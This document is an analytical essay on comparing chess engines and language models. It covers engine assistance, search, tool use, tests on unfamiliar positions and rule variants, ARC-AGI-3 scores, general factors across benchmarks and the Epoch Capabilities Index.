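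Harini and colleagues call the gap between the last two rows "verbalization debt", the loss from putting an engine's knowledge into words. Some of this loss may be due to the text they chose, which left out Leela's probabilities for the less likely moves. A longer list could have included these probabilities, and they may matter for judging whether a puzzle is interesting.

The connection also affected how the model used Leela's advice. When the model received only text, it mostly adopted Leela's top move on every task. When it had access to Leela's internal state, it still did so when trying to play well, but when predicting human moves it most often consulted Leela and then chose a different move. This is often correct because ordinary players often miss the engine's move, and in such cases the final answer depends on a judgement that Leela does not make.

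### Search outside and inside a language model

A language model can also be joined to a search procedure instead of a finished engine. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the same design as Gemini, using only text about board games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. It learned to make these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations. It can also write the position that follows a move, so a search program can use it without separate code for the rules.

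In external search, a program runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, and a language model supplies the positions, the legal moves and their values.

| Search passes per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Schultz and colleagues calibrated these figures against ratings from fast engine games. They warn that the estimates for the searching versions are not accurate, because those versions are too slow to play at that speed. The steady rise in the estimates with more search is more reliable than the individual numbers.

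In internal search, the model writes out the search tree itself, without an outside program to manage it. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to do this using search trees converted to text. Within one response, the model lists promising moves, the opponent's replies and their values, then uses these to choose a move. In one example, the model at first preferred the wrong move, but found the only winning one after looking a step further along its top three lines. The model played better when it wrote larger trees.

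If we refuse to credit the model with the external search because people wrote the search program, we should also refuse to credit Leela with its search, since people wrote that program too. Internal search avoids this problem because the model carries out every step itself, though it learned from values that Stockfish supplied.

Neither version shows that a general language model can play this well. Schultz and colleagues' model learned only from games and cannot hold a conversation. They see no fundamental obstacle to adding ordinary language to a larger model of this kind, but they did not test one. Their results do show that a system with a language model's design can play very strong chess. But the model is about as narrow as an engine, so its strength is not evidence of how a system that handles thousands of tasks compares with one that handles a single game.

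### Calling Stockfish as a tool

Suppose a user asks a general language model for the best move in a chess position, and it runs Stockfish and reports the answer. One argument for crediting the model is that it recognised that it needed help, chose a suitable program, wrote the position in the right notation and read the output correctly. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also supports giving credit, because it does not depend on how an agent produces its actions. Stockfish's network learned from Leela's scores, so if borrowed knowledge disqualified a system, Stockfish would lose much of its credit too.

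The argument against crediting the language model with the system's chess skill is that a short script could pass each position to Stockfish and return the move, and it would play just as well. Replacing Stockfish with a weak engine would make the system play much worse, so the chess score measures Stockfish's skill rather than the language model's.

This suggests crediting a part with the difference it makes compared with a simple substitute. The language model then gets almost no credit for the moves, but it gets credit for explaining them usefully, which the script could not do. In Queen, a simple substitute for the language model would be a program that plays Leela's preferred move. Judging by the reported ratings, that program would be 290 points stronger than Queen, so the language model reduces Queen's playing strength.

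The same problem arises when people use tools. We credit an accountant with a tax return prepared on a computer, but not a chess player with moves received through a hidden earpiece. We treat them differently because the accountant's client wants a correct return, while a tournament is meant to compare the players.

Tournaments ban engines during play, but engines are central to preparation, as Jacobs explains in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. Players may use whatever they remember when the game starts. The same rule for machines would allow Schultz and colleagues' model, which learned from Stockfish but does not consult it, and would forbid calling Stockfish during the game.

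Queen is harder to classify. Its developers supply Leela as part of the model, but Leela's network runs afresh on every position, which is more like using an engine than having learned from one. The classification should not depend on how the software is packaged, because a developer could put Stockfish and a language model in the same file without changing any moves.

### Writing an engine

A language model that writes its own chess engine deserves more credit than one that calls Stockfish, because a short script could replace only the second, but the credit is for programming. Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov, and this did not show that they could have beaten him themselves.

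We also need to subtract the strength an engine had before the language model worked on it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* describes how Nicholas Carlini used Claude to improve existing engines for a 1995-era computer. With ten seconds per move, the 1996 engine Crafty had a rating of about 2400 on that machine. After Claude added modern features, Crafty reached 3000. At most, Claude can be credited with the gain of about 600 points, and even that drew on techniques other programmers had developed.

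Carlini also chose the goal and directed the project, which may be a large part of the work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the researcher Eric Jang discusses rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo with AI tools. Models were already good at writing code, running experiments and tuning settings, but they struggled to choose the next question and to abandon dead ends. A strong engine built under a person's direction is evidence of what the person and the model can do together. To credit the model alone, we would need to know how well it does when told only to build a strong engine.

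### The question each rule answers

If we want to know whether a language model or a chess engine is better at chess, we should not let the language model use an engine during the game, since we would then partly be comparing one engine with another. Without an engine, the language model clearly loses.

To judge how efficiently a system learns, we also have to look at its training. In Chollet's terms, Leela's network is part of what Queen's learning procedure started with, and Stockfish's corrections are part of its experience. Queen's rise from 1782 to 2697 is weak evidence of efficient learning because the procedure started with a network that already played better than the finished model.

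Someone deciding which system to use should count everything available at the time, including tools. We cannot rank a language model alone against Stockfish without choosing how to weight chess against other tasks. But a language model that reliably passes on Stockfish's moves ties with Stockfish at chess and does better at nearly everything else, so it ranks higher under any positive weights.

That victory is less significant than it sounds, because Stockfish bundled with a pocket calculator also ranks above Stockfish alone. The language model can do much more than the calculator, but its chess still comes from a specialized program that somebody else built. Such programs exist only for problems that people have already encountered and thought worth solving.

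## Tests with changed rules and unfamiliar problems

Legg and Hutter's remark that Kasparov, unlike Deep Blue, would cope with new chess rules suggests that we can also compare systems by changing the task and seeing how much skill they keep. Changing the positions or the rules hurts a player who relies on remembered moves much more than one who works moves out from the rules. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

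An ordinary test score can reflect both memorization and generalization. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters that can only do chess puzzles, beat recent open-source chess-trained language models on a large set of beginner puzzles. A model can therefore score well on puzzles without a wider grasp of the game.

A system may also do worse on a new task simply because the task is harder. Kasparov would probably play worse under new rules. To show that a system depends on memory, researchers have to keep the difficulty the same or measure how others do on the same new tasks.

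### Positions graded by familiarity

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared language models on 1,500 positions, 500 at each of three levels of familiarity. AI companies do not publish their training data, so they used a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players as a substitute. The familiar positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. The intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not occur in it. For the distant positions, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, creating boards that people would almost never reach in a real game.

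Each model read the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation and named a move. Pleiss and colleagues then measured the centipawn loss, which is how much worse the mover's position became in Stockfish's judgement. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave the full 1,000 for an illegal move. The share of legal moves fell with each grade:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
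| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

At their lowest reasoning settings, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules in 51.6% of the distant positions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 72.0%. Claude's figure is somewhat too high because the model often started explaining before it gave a move and ran out of tokens. Without those answers, the figure would be 54.3%.

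Move quality also fell as positions became less familiar. In familiar positions, the legal moves that GPT-5 chose with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much value as random moves. Without more reasoning, no GPT model did better than random play in positions far from familiar ones.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because a system that has learned the rules should be able to apply them on any board. But the side to move was also in check in 54% of the distant positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has to deal with it at once. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made almost all its illegal moves in distant positions while in check. Its rate was 21.9% when it was in check and 0.9% when it was not. The models without reasoning also struggled when they were not in check. In such positions, GPT-4o's rate of illegal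 moves rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in distant ones.

More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in distant ones. The ratio of its loss in distant positions to its loss in familiar ones rose from about 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, but the absolute reductions suggest otherwise. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 40 centipawns per move in familiar positions and nearly 550 in distant ones, and the ratio grew only because the loss in familiar positions was already so small. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens for each distant position, compared with 3,400 for each familiar one, and still lost an average of 299 centipawns per move in distant positions, about the value of a knight.

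Leela took the same test with two seconds per move. Its average loss rose from about 4 centipawns in familiar positions to 54 in distant ones. This 14-fold increase is close to GPT-5's 16-fold increase with minimal reasoning, so a steep relative decline is not unique to language models. Either the distant positions are harder for everyone, or Leela also plays worse because they are unfamiliar, since it learned from games that people or engines could play.

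No humans took the test, but Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. This suggests that people keep to the rules when a board looks strange, but detecting a check is much easier than finding a good move.

### Swapped pieces and rotated boards

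An older experiment controls difficulty better. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the conditions of 11 familiar tasks but kept the reasoning the same, such as by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. In the chess task, a model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal, from the normal starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. After the swap, White cannot begin by moving a knight to f3, the most common knight move in ordinary chess, because the nearest knight starts on f1. Wu and colleagues also asked where the knights and bishops started, to check that the model had understood the change.

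Across the tasks, GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance under the altered conditions, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. Checking a chess opening takes the same steps from the normal or altered starting position, so a worse result from the altered one is good evidence that a model relied partly on remembered openings. However, all four models date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models.

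*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with changes that should not affect the answer. If a chess board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating it by 180 degrees doesn't change which side is winning or by how much. Six models scored 500 positions before and after such a rotation. The most consistent model's two scores were within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs.

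Many of the failures look like misreadings of the text. In 818 answers, the models rejected a rotated position by claiming that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one. Forsyth–Edwards Notation starts with Black's back row and ends with White's, so the white king normally appears near the end. After rotation, the white king was on one of the two rows nearest Black's side in 444 of the 500 positions. GPT-5.1 rarely refused to answer, but its scores differed by more than three pawns in 352 of the 366 pairs for which it gave two ordinary scores.

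Smaller changes reduced consistency less. GPT-5.1 was consistent in 73.2% of pairs when the board was mirrored left to right, and in 97.4% when an English description replaced the notation. Five of the six models ran without reasoning, so these results provide little evidence of how well a model can reconstruct a rotated board when it has time to reason.

Engines can also be inconsistent. Hu and colleagues describe earlier tests in which both Stockfish and Leela sometimes scored equivalent positions differently, although Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs of positions that Stockfish had scored within 0.8 of a pawn of each other, so their results do not measure how often Stockfish would have been inconsistent.

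### A current model and an unfamiliar question

AI companies have since replaced all of these models. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) is the closest test of a current one. It kept the normal rules of chess but asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work out how a position had come about, rather than choose the next move. In some puzzles, the model had to construct a game that reached the position in an exact number of moves, and in others it had to prove which moves must have come last. It answered correctly in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code.

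These figures understate Astra's ability, because Pricope chose most of the 12 puzzles partly on the basis of Astra's failures. The 12 came from a set of 58, each of which Astra attempted twice. It solved 11 of the 58 both times and failed the other 47 at least once. The puzzles' composers also designed them to challenge experienced solvers.

Astra's mistakes are more informative than its score. One puzzle required a game of 45 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Astra found a legal game of 47 and wrote that 45 was impossible because a pawn blocked a bishop's path. In the actual solution, the bishop passes through the pawn's square before the pawn gets there, so Astra had treated a temporary obstacle as permanent. Because Astra's game was legal, this failure differs from the ones in Pleiss and colleagues' distant positions.

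Stockfish cannot solve these puzzles either, because it only searches forwards from a position. Pricope notes that specialist programs can already reconstruct such games, but people had to write those programs for that purpose.

### Changing the rules for an engine

Stockfish can play Fischer random chess only because its programmers prepared it for the shuffled starting positions. In Horde, a variant further from ordinary chess, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) used Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for variants, as the opponent in Horde because ordinary Stockfish aims for checkmate and White has no king to mate. Stockfish therefore still has Deep Blue's limitation that someone has to put new rules into the code. A user can explain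 Horde to a language model in two sentences, although the model may not play it well.

Mészáros and colleagues wanted to test a network of their own, which has 270 million parameters and chooses moves without search. They trained it to imitate Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess, then had it play three games, both on Lichess and against five weakened versions of Stockfish or Fairy-Stockfish:

| Game | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Place among six players |
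|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 1550 | 3rd |
| Fischer random chess | 99.36% | 1571 | 5th |
| Horde | 95.96% | 1178 | 6th |

There was no way to specify the aim of Horde to the network. It still made mostly legal moves, because the pieces move much as they do in ordinary chess, and it won 107 of its 500 games against the engines. What it had learned about how pieces move carried over much better than what it had learned about how to win.

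This result also limits what we can conclude from Pleiss and colleagues' test. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network chose a legal move 90.2% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the distant positions. The two sets of boards are not equally difficult, because Black had only a king on the knight boards, so White was never in check. Still, a transformer can learn rules that hold up on strange boards. GPT-5's failures may be due more to how little of its training involved chess positions than to any general limit of such networks.

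In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess. One banned castling, another made stalemate a win, and others allowed pawns to move sideways or players to capture their own pieces. The researchers used the same settings for each version, and the resulting networks often used the new moves. These games had no established players to compare the networks with, so the researchers could not formally measure the networks' strength and relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

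AlphaZero's training procedure therefore works well with new rules, once a programmer has supplied them. But each network started from random weights, so nothing AlphaZero had learned about ordinary chess helped it with the new version. If castling disappeared, Kasparov would still know how to win an endgame or trap a queen, so he would not have to start again.

### Games with no instructions

Unlike the tests above, in which the player or its programmer knows the rules, ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to discover them. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, launched this set of small video games in March 2026 to test how efficiently systems acquire new skills. The launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Language models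 are told in the prompt "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but not what counts as winning or what the keys do.

The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also tested whether two games were too alike by looking for one program that could solve both. If this program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

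Completing a level is not enough for full marks. The score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%. The human figure comes from a fairly good player among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the human figure cannot push the total above 100%. Testers stop the AI once it has used five times the typical human number of actions. A score near zero can therefore mean the AI completed some easy levels slowly.

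When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

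Astra's two scores differ because of what it could remember. Under the standard harness, it kept only the notes it wrote in its replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above the 62.7% it reached at maximum effort without it. Its main difficulty under the standard harness was apparently retaining what it had learned. The adapter seems the fairer basis for a comparison with people, who do not forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness treats every company's models alike, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage without the adapter.

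With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even after models began to solve the games. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

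### Could the models have practised?

A novelty test loses its value if developers train their models on enough similar problems. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) though the prompt had not mentioned it. Keeping puzzles private offers limited protection, because a company can generate millions of similar ones and train on those.

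The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to use different mechanics from the public ones. One early experiment suggests that narrow preparation does not carry over well. With a harness that researchers had built around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one other game and 0% on another. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise from below 1% to almost 100% came from practice on similar games. But Astra still had to work out the rules and goal of each private game by playing it, and it did so in fewer actions than most people who finished. Even if practice made it good at this kind of game, it had learned something more general than the solutions to particular games. ARC Prize points out that all the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the test, and does not claim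 that Astra has general intelligence.

Stockfish cannot attempt any of these games. AlphaZero's procedure might learn one if a programmer gave it the rules and let it practise, but that would be a different test. Tomašev and colleagues mention a later version that learned Atari games without an exact simulator. That version also learned from a great deal of play, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the start.

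Astra can also write something like an engine. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote search programs for individual games, including a maze solver that it extended with rules for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no tools. Human programmers had to adapt Fairy-Stockfish to new games, but Astra worked out the rules and wrote the programs itself.

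### Why the results differ

Language models look brittle in the chess tests and adaptable in ARC-AGI-3, partly because the chess tests mostly used older models with little or no reasoning. Moderate reasoning alone raised GPT-5's share of legal moves in distant positions from 35% to 88%, and GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model.

Feedback probably matters too. A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees what each action does and can correct a wrong idea about the rules, whereas a model in Pleiss and colleagues' test gave one answer and got no feedback on whether it was legal.

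The tests also differ in what the player must do after learning the rules. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that ordinary people can finish within about 20 minutes, and the challenge is to discover how they work. Chess has well-known rules but can require long and exact calculation. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but failed most of Pricope's chess puzzles, so a model that learns simple rules quickly may still misjudge their consequences many moves later.

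Language models can adapt to new rules better than chess engines can. They can attempt a new game from a description, or by trial and error alone, while Stockfish needs a programmer to change its code first. But Legg and Hutter said that Kasparov would still be a *formidable* player under new rules, and none of these tests shows a language model reaching that standard in a chess variant. To find out whether one can, a tester could invent a variant, give the rules to GPT-6 Astra and to strong human players, allow each the same few practice games, and then have them play each other.

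## Statistics across many tasks: general factors and capability scales

A chess variant or a video game tests one kind of ability at a time. Over a century ago, psychologists gave the same people many different tests and asked whether one number could summarise the results. Their methods measure how scores vary together across a population, and researchers have since applied them to language models.

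### How psychologists infer a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests.

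A general factor, or *g*, summarises the pattern in one number per person. It is commonly calculated by adding up a person's test scores, weighted to capture as much of the difference between people as possible. Suppose there are four tests, each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and each test contributes one unit of variance (a measure of how much people differ). The best total then captures 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 of the four units, or 62.5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only one unit, or 25%. Twenty tests with the same correlation would give only 52.5%, so percentages from different sets of tests are not directly comparable. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

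"General" here describes how scores vary together in a population, not how many tasks anyone can do. Ilić and Gignac point out that this pattern appears at every level of human ability, and researchers have also found it in dogs and orangutans.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric* g, the statistical pattern of positive correlations between tests, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that would explain it. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each one drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Others suggest that abilities help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn almost everything else. All three explanations predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

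### Chess skill and general ability in people

If chess needs intelligence, good players should also do well on intelligence tests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed) was 0.24. Squaring this correlation shows that about 6% of the variance in chess skill is associated with ability. Players one standard deviation above the mean in chess skill would average about 0.24 standard deviations above the mean in ability, or less than four IQ points.

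The correlation between chess skill and reasoning about new problems was higher in young people (0.32) than in adults (0.11), and higher in unranked players (0.32) than in ranked ones (0.14). One possible reason is that experienced players rely more on what they have learned about chess. But the adults were all ranked and most of the young people were not, so we can't separate the effects of age and skill in these studies. Ranked players also differ less from each other in strength, which tends to lower a correlation.

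Across studies that used a full IQ test, the average correlation was even weaker, at 0.10, and could be due to chance. It is based on only six results, and rises to 0.24 without one small group of elite young players, in which the *less* intelligent tended to be stronger. Chess players also seem to be an unusual group, with an average IQ of 120.5 in the five studies that reported it. Overall, the evidence supports a modest link between chess skill and general ability in people, weaker than the popular image of the chess genius suggests.

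### Giving Stockfish an IQ

This link between chess skill and intelligence fails when applied to an engine. It would give Stockfish an IQ of 153, although Stockfish cannot answer any question on an IQ test. The average Elo rating in Burgoyne and colleagues' studies was 2018. One of the CCRL lists gives Stockfish 3829, which is about nine standard deviations higher, taking the Elo system's figure of 200 points per standard deviation. Multiplying nine by the correlation of 0.24 gives about 2.2 standard deviations of ability, or 33 IQ points. Adding these to the players' average IQ of 120.5 gives 153.

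The calculation uses ratings from different pools and extends a trend far beyond the players who produced it. Correcting these technical errors would not help, because the 0.24 was measured in people. Stockfish has no counterpart to whatever links chess to other abilities in people, such as a good memory or an early interest in difficult problems. Its developers improved its chess without giving it anything that would help with vocabulary.

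IQ tests have the same limitation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that IQ scores correlate with a wider ability in one species at best, so a language model's high score doesn't show that it has that ability.

We also can't replace the human correlation with one calculated among chess engines. Every engine scores zero on a vocabulary test, so the scores don't vary, and calculating their correlation with chess strength would require dividing by zero.

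Mixing the two kinds of system is worse. Suppose three language models score 10, 20 and 30 on a chess test and 60, 70 and 80 on a quiz. The correlation between the two tests is 1. If we add an engine that scores 100 on chess and 0 on the quiz, the correlation falls to −0.91, even though the tests are the same.

Among language models, chess results seem to correlate with other abilities. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* groups Epoch AI's chess puzzles with tests of agency and economically valuable work, and suggests that they may all require multi-step reasoning. The method is rough, but this explanation fits Epoch AI's reason for using the puzzles. Epoch AI considers the broader significance of chess low, but thinks the puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning. So a high chess score may be decent evidence of wider ability in a language model but no evidence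 of it in an engine.

### General factors in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text, together explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). A single total score would hide this trade-off. With so few models, though, the analysis fitted the data poorly, so the number of factors is tentative.

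Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, many of them slight variants of each other, and kept 591 that seemed reasonably distinct. The correlations among 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

This factor is stronger than the one in people, but part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, and a language model doesn't get tired or have a bad day, so its scores contain less random error than people's. The tests were also alike, since all were verbal or mathematical and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill the models acquired in training. Chollet would expect it to reflect achievement, since these tests don't control for what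 a model has already practised.

Later studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models, and concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a large public leaderboard. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks.

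| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | Large leaderboard sample | 19 | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages come from different methods, so the order of the rows means little. Burnell and colleagues' figure is low partly because they divided the variance among three correlated factors, and Krakauer's is high partly because there were only five tests. In all the studies, a language model that does well on one of the tests usually does well on the rest.

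### Size, date and training data

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The general factor in language models could have a similar cause, since the models differ enormously in size and newer ones tend to be better than older ones at everything.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain in score occurring below about 10 billion parameters. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer did the same with release dates, and the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Size and release date therefore explain some of the general factor, but much of it remained in both studies.

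Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In an alternative analysis that includes size, it breaks up into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But that analysis also assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and test score, so that equal gains in ability add less to a score near 0% or 100%. Kearns also tried the S-shaped relation without size and got almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shaped relation is enough to break up the dominant factor by itself. Whether language models have one main ability or two depends here on how the researcher converts test scores into ability, and the researcher can't use the correlations to choose the conversion.

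Other shared causes are harder to remove. Krakauer notes that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that AI companies work to improve their models' scores on known benchmarks. People who take an IQ test are a sample from a natural population, whereas each new language model is an attempt to improve on the last.

Krakauer also suggests that the factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. Its share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Samples this small provide very little evidence of a decline. A decline would make sense if companies had begun to specialise, but confirming it would require a much larger sample of recent models.

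The factor can still be useful if it reflects a shared cause. If larger models with more training text are better at nearly everything, one test result helps predict the others, but only for systems that share that cause. The Leela network inside Queen is larger than some early language models, but its size doesn't help it understand text because it never trained on any.

### A test question as an opponent

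A general factor requires every model to have taken the same tests, and language models seldom have. Old benchmarks become too easy, and developers stop running them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for students who sat different exams, avoids this problem by estimating the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for its own index:

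expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

This is the Elo formula with different symbols. Elo uses powers of 10 and divides the rating difference by 400, while this formula uses powers of e and multiplies the difference by α. The two are identical when α is ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576. The model is the player, the benchmark is the opponent, and a correct answer is a win. Chess sites rate their puzzles the same way, raising a puzzle's rating whenever a player fails to solve it.

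For example, Epoch's scale puts GPT-5 at 150. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and GPT-5's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. A chess player rated 168 Elo points above an opponent has the same expected score. Another benchmark, WeirdML, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is 59%, equivalent to a lead of 64 Elo points. Although the two formulas have the same form, points on Epoch's scale can't be converted to Elo points at a fixed rate, because the slope varies between benchmarks but is the same for every chess opponent.

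Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other value is relative to these two.

### Stockfish on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ratings of two chess players who have never met can be compared if they have played some of the same opponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to use this principle to combine benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score. One of the benchmarks is Chess Puzzles, so Stockfish could in theory get a score on the index.

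Stockfish produced the answer key for Chess Puzzles, so at full strength it should score close to 100%. It cannot attempt the other 58 benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to give a model an index value, because scores near the extremes barely help to place a model on the scale. Stockfish would have no scores in that range, so it would get no index value.

To see what the rule prevents, suppose all 59 benchmarks had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and we set the engine's index, C, so that its expected total score equals its actual total. Epoch's procedure is more complex but has the same problem. If the 58 benchmarks the engine can't answer count as zeros, its average score is 1/59, or 1.7%, and its index is 150 − ln(58)/0.1, or about 109. If they count as missing, only the perfect chess score remains. That would make the index infinite, but Epoch trims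 perfect scores to 99.9%, which gives 150 + ln(999)/0.1, or about 219.

Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected benchmark scores, and doing the same here shows what each number implies:

| The 58 other benchmarks count as | Engine's index | Implied chess score | Implied score on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 109 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Missing | 219 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Outside the scale | None | None | None |

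Scoring the engine's blank entries as zeros places it far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, which badly understates its chess ability. If the blanks are treated as missing data instead, the engine ranks far above GPT-5, and the index badly overstates its ability on the other 58 benchmarks.

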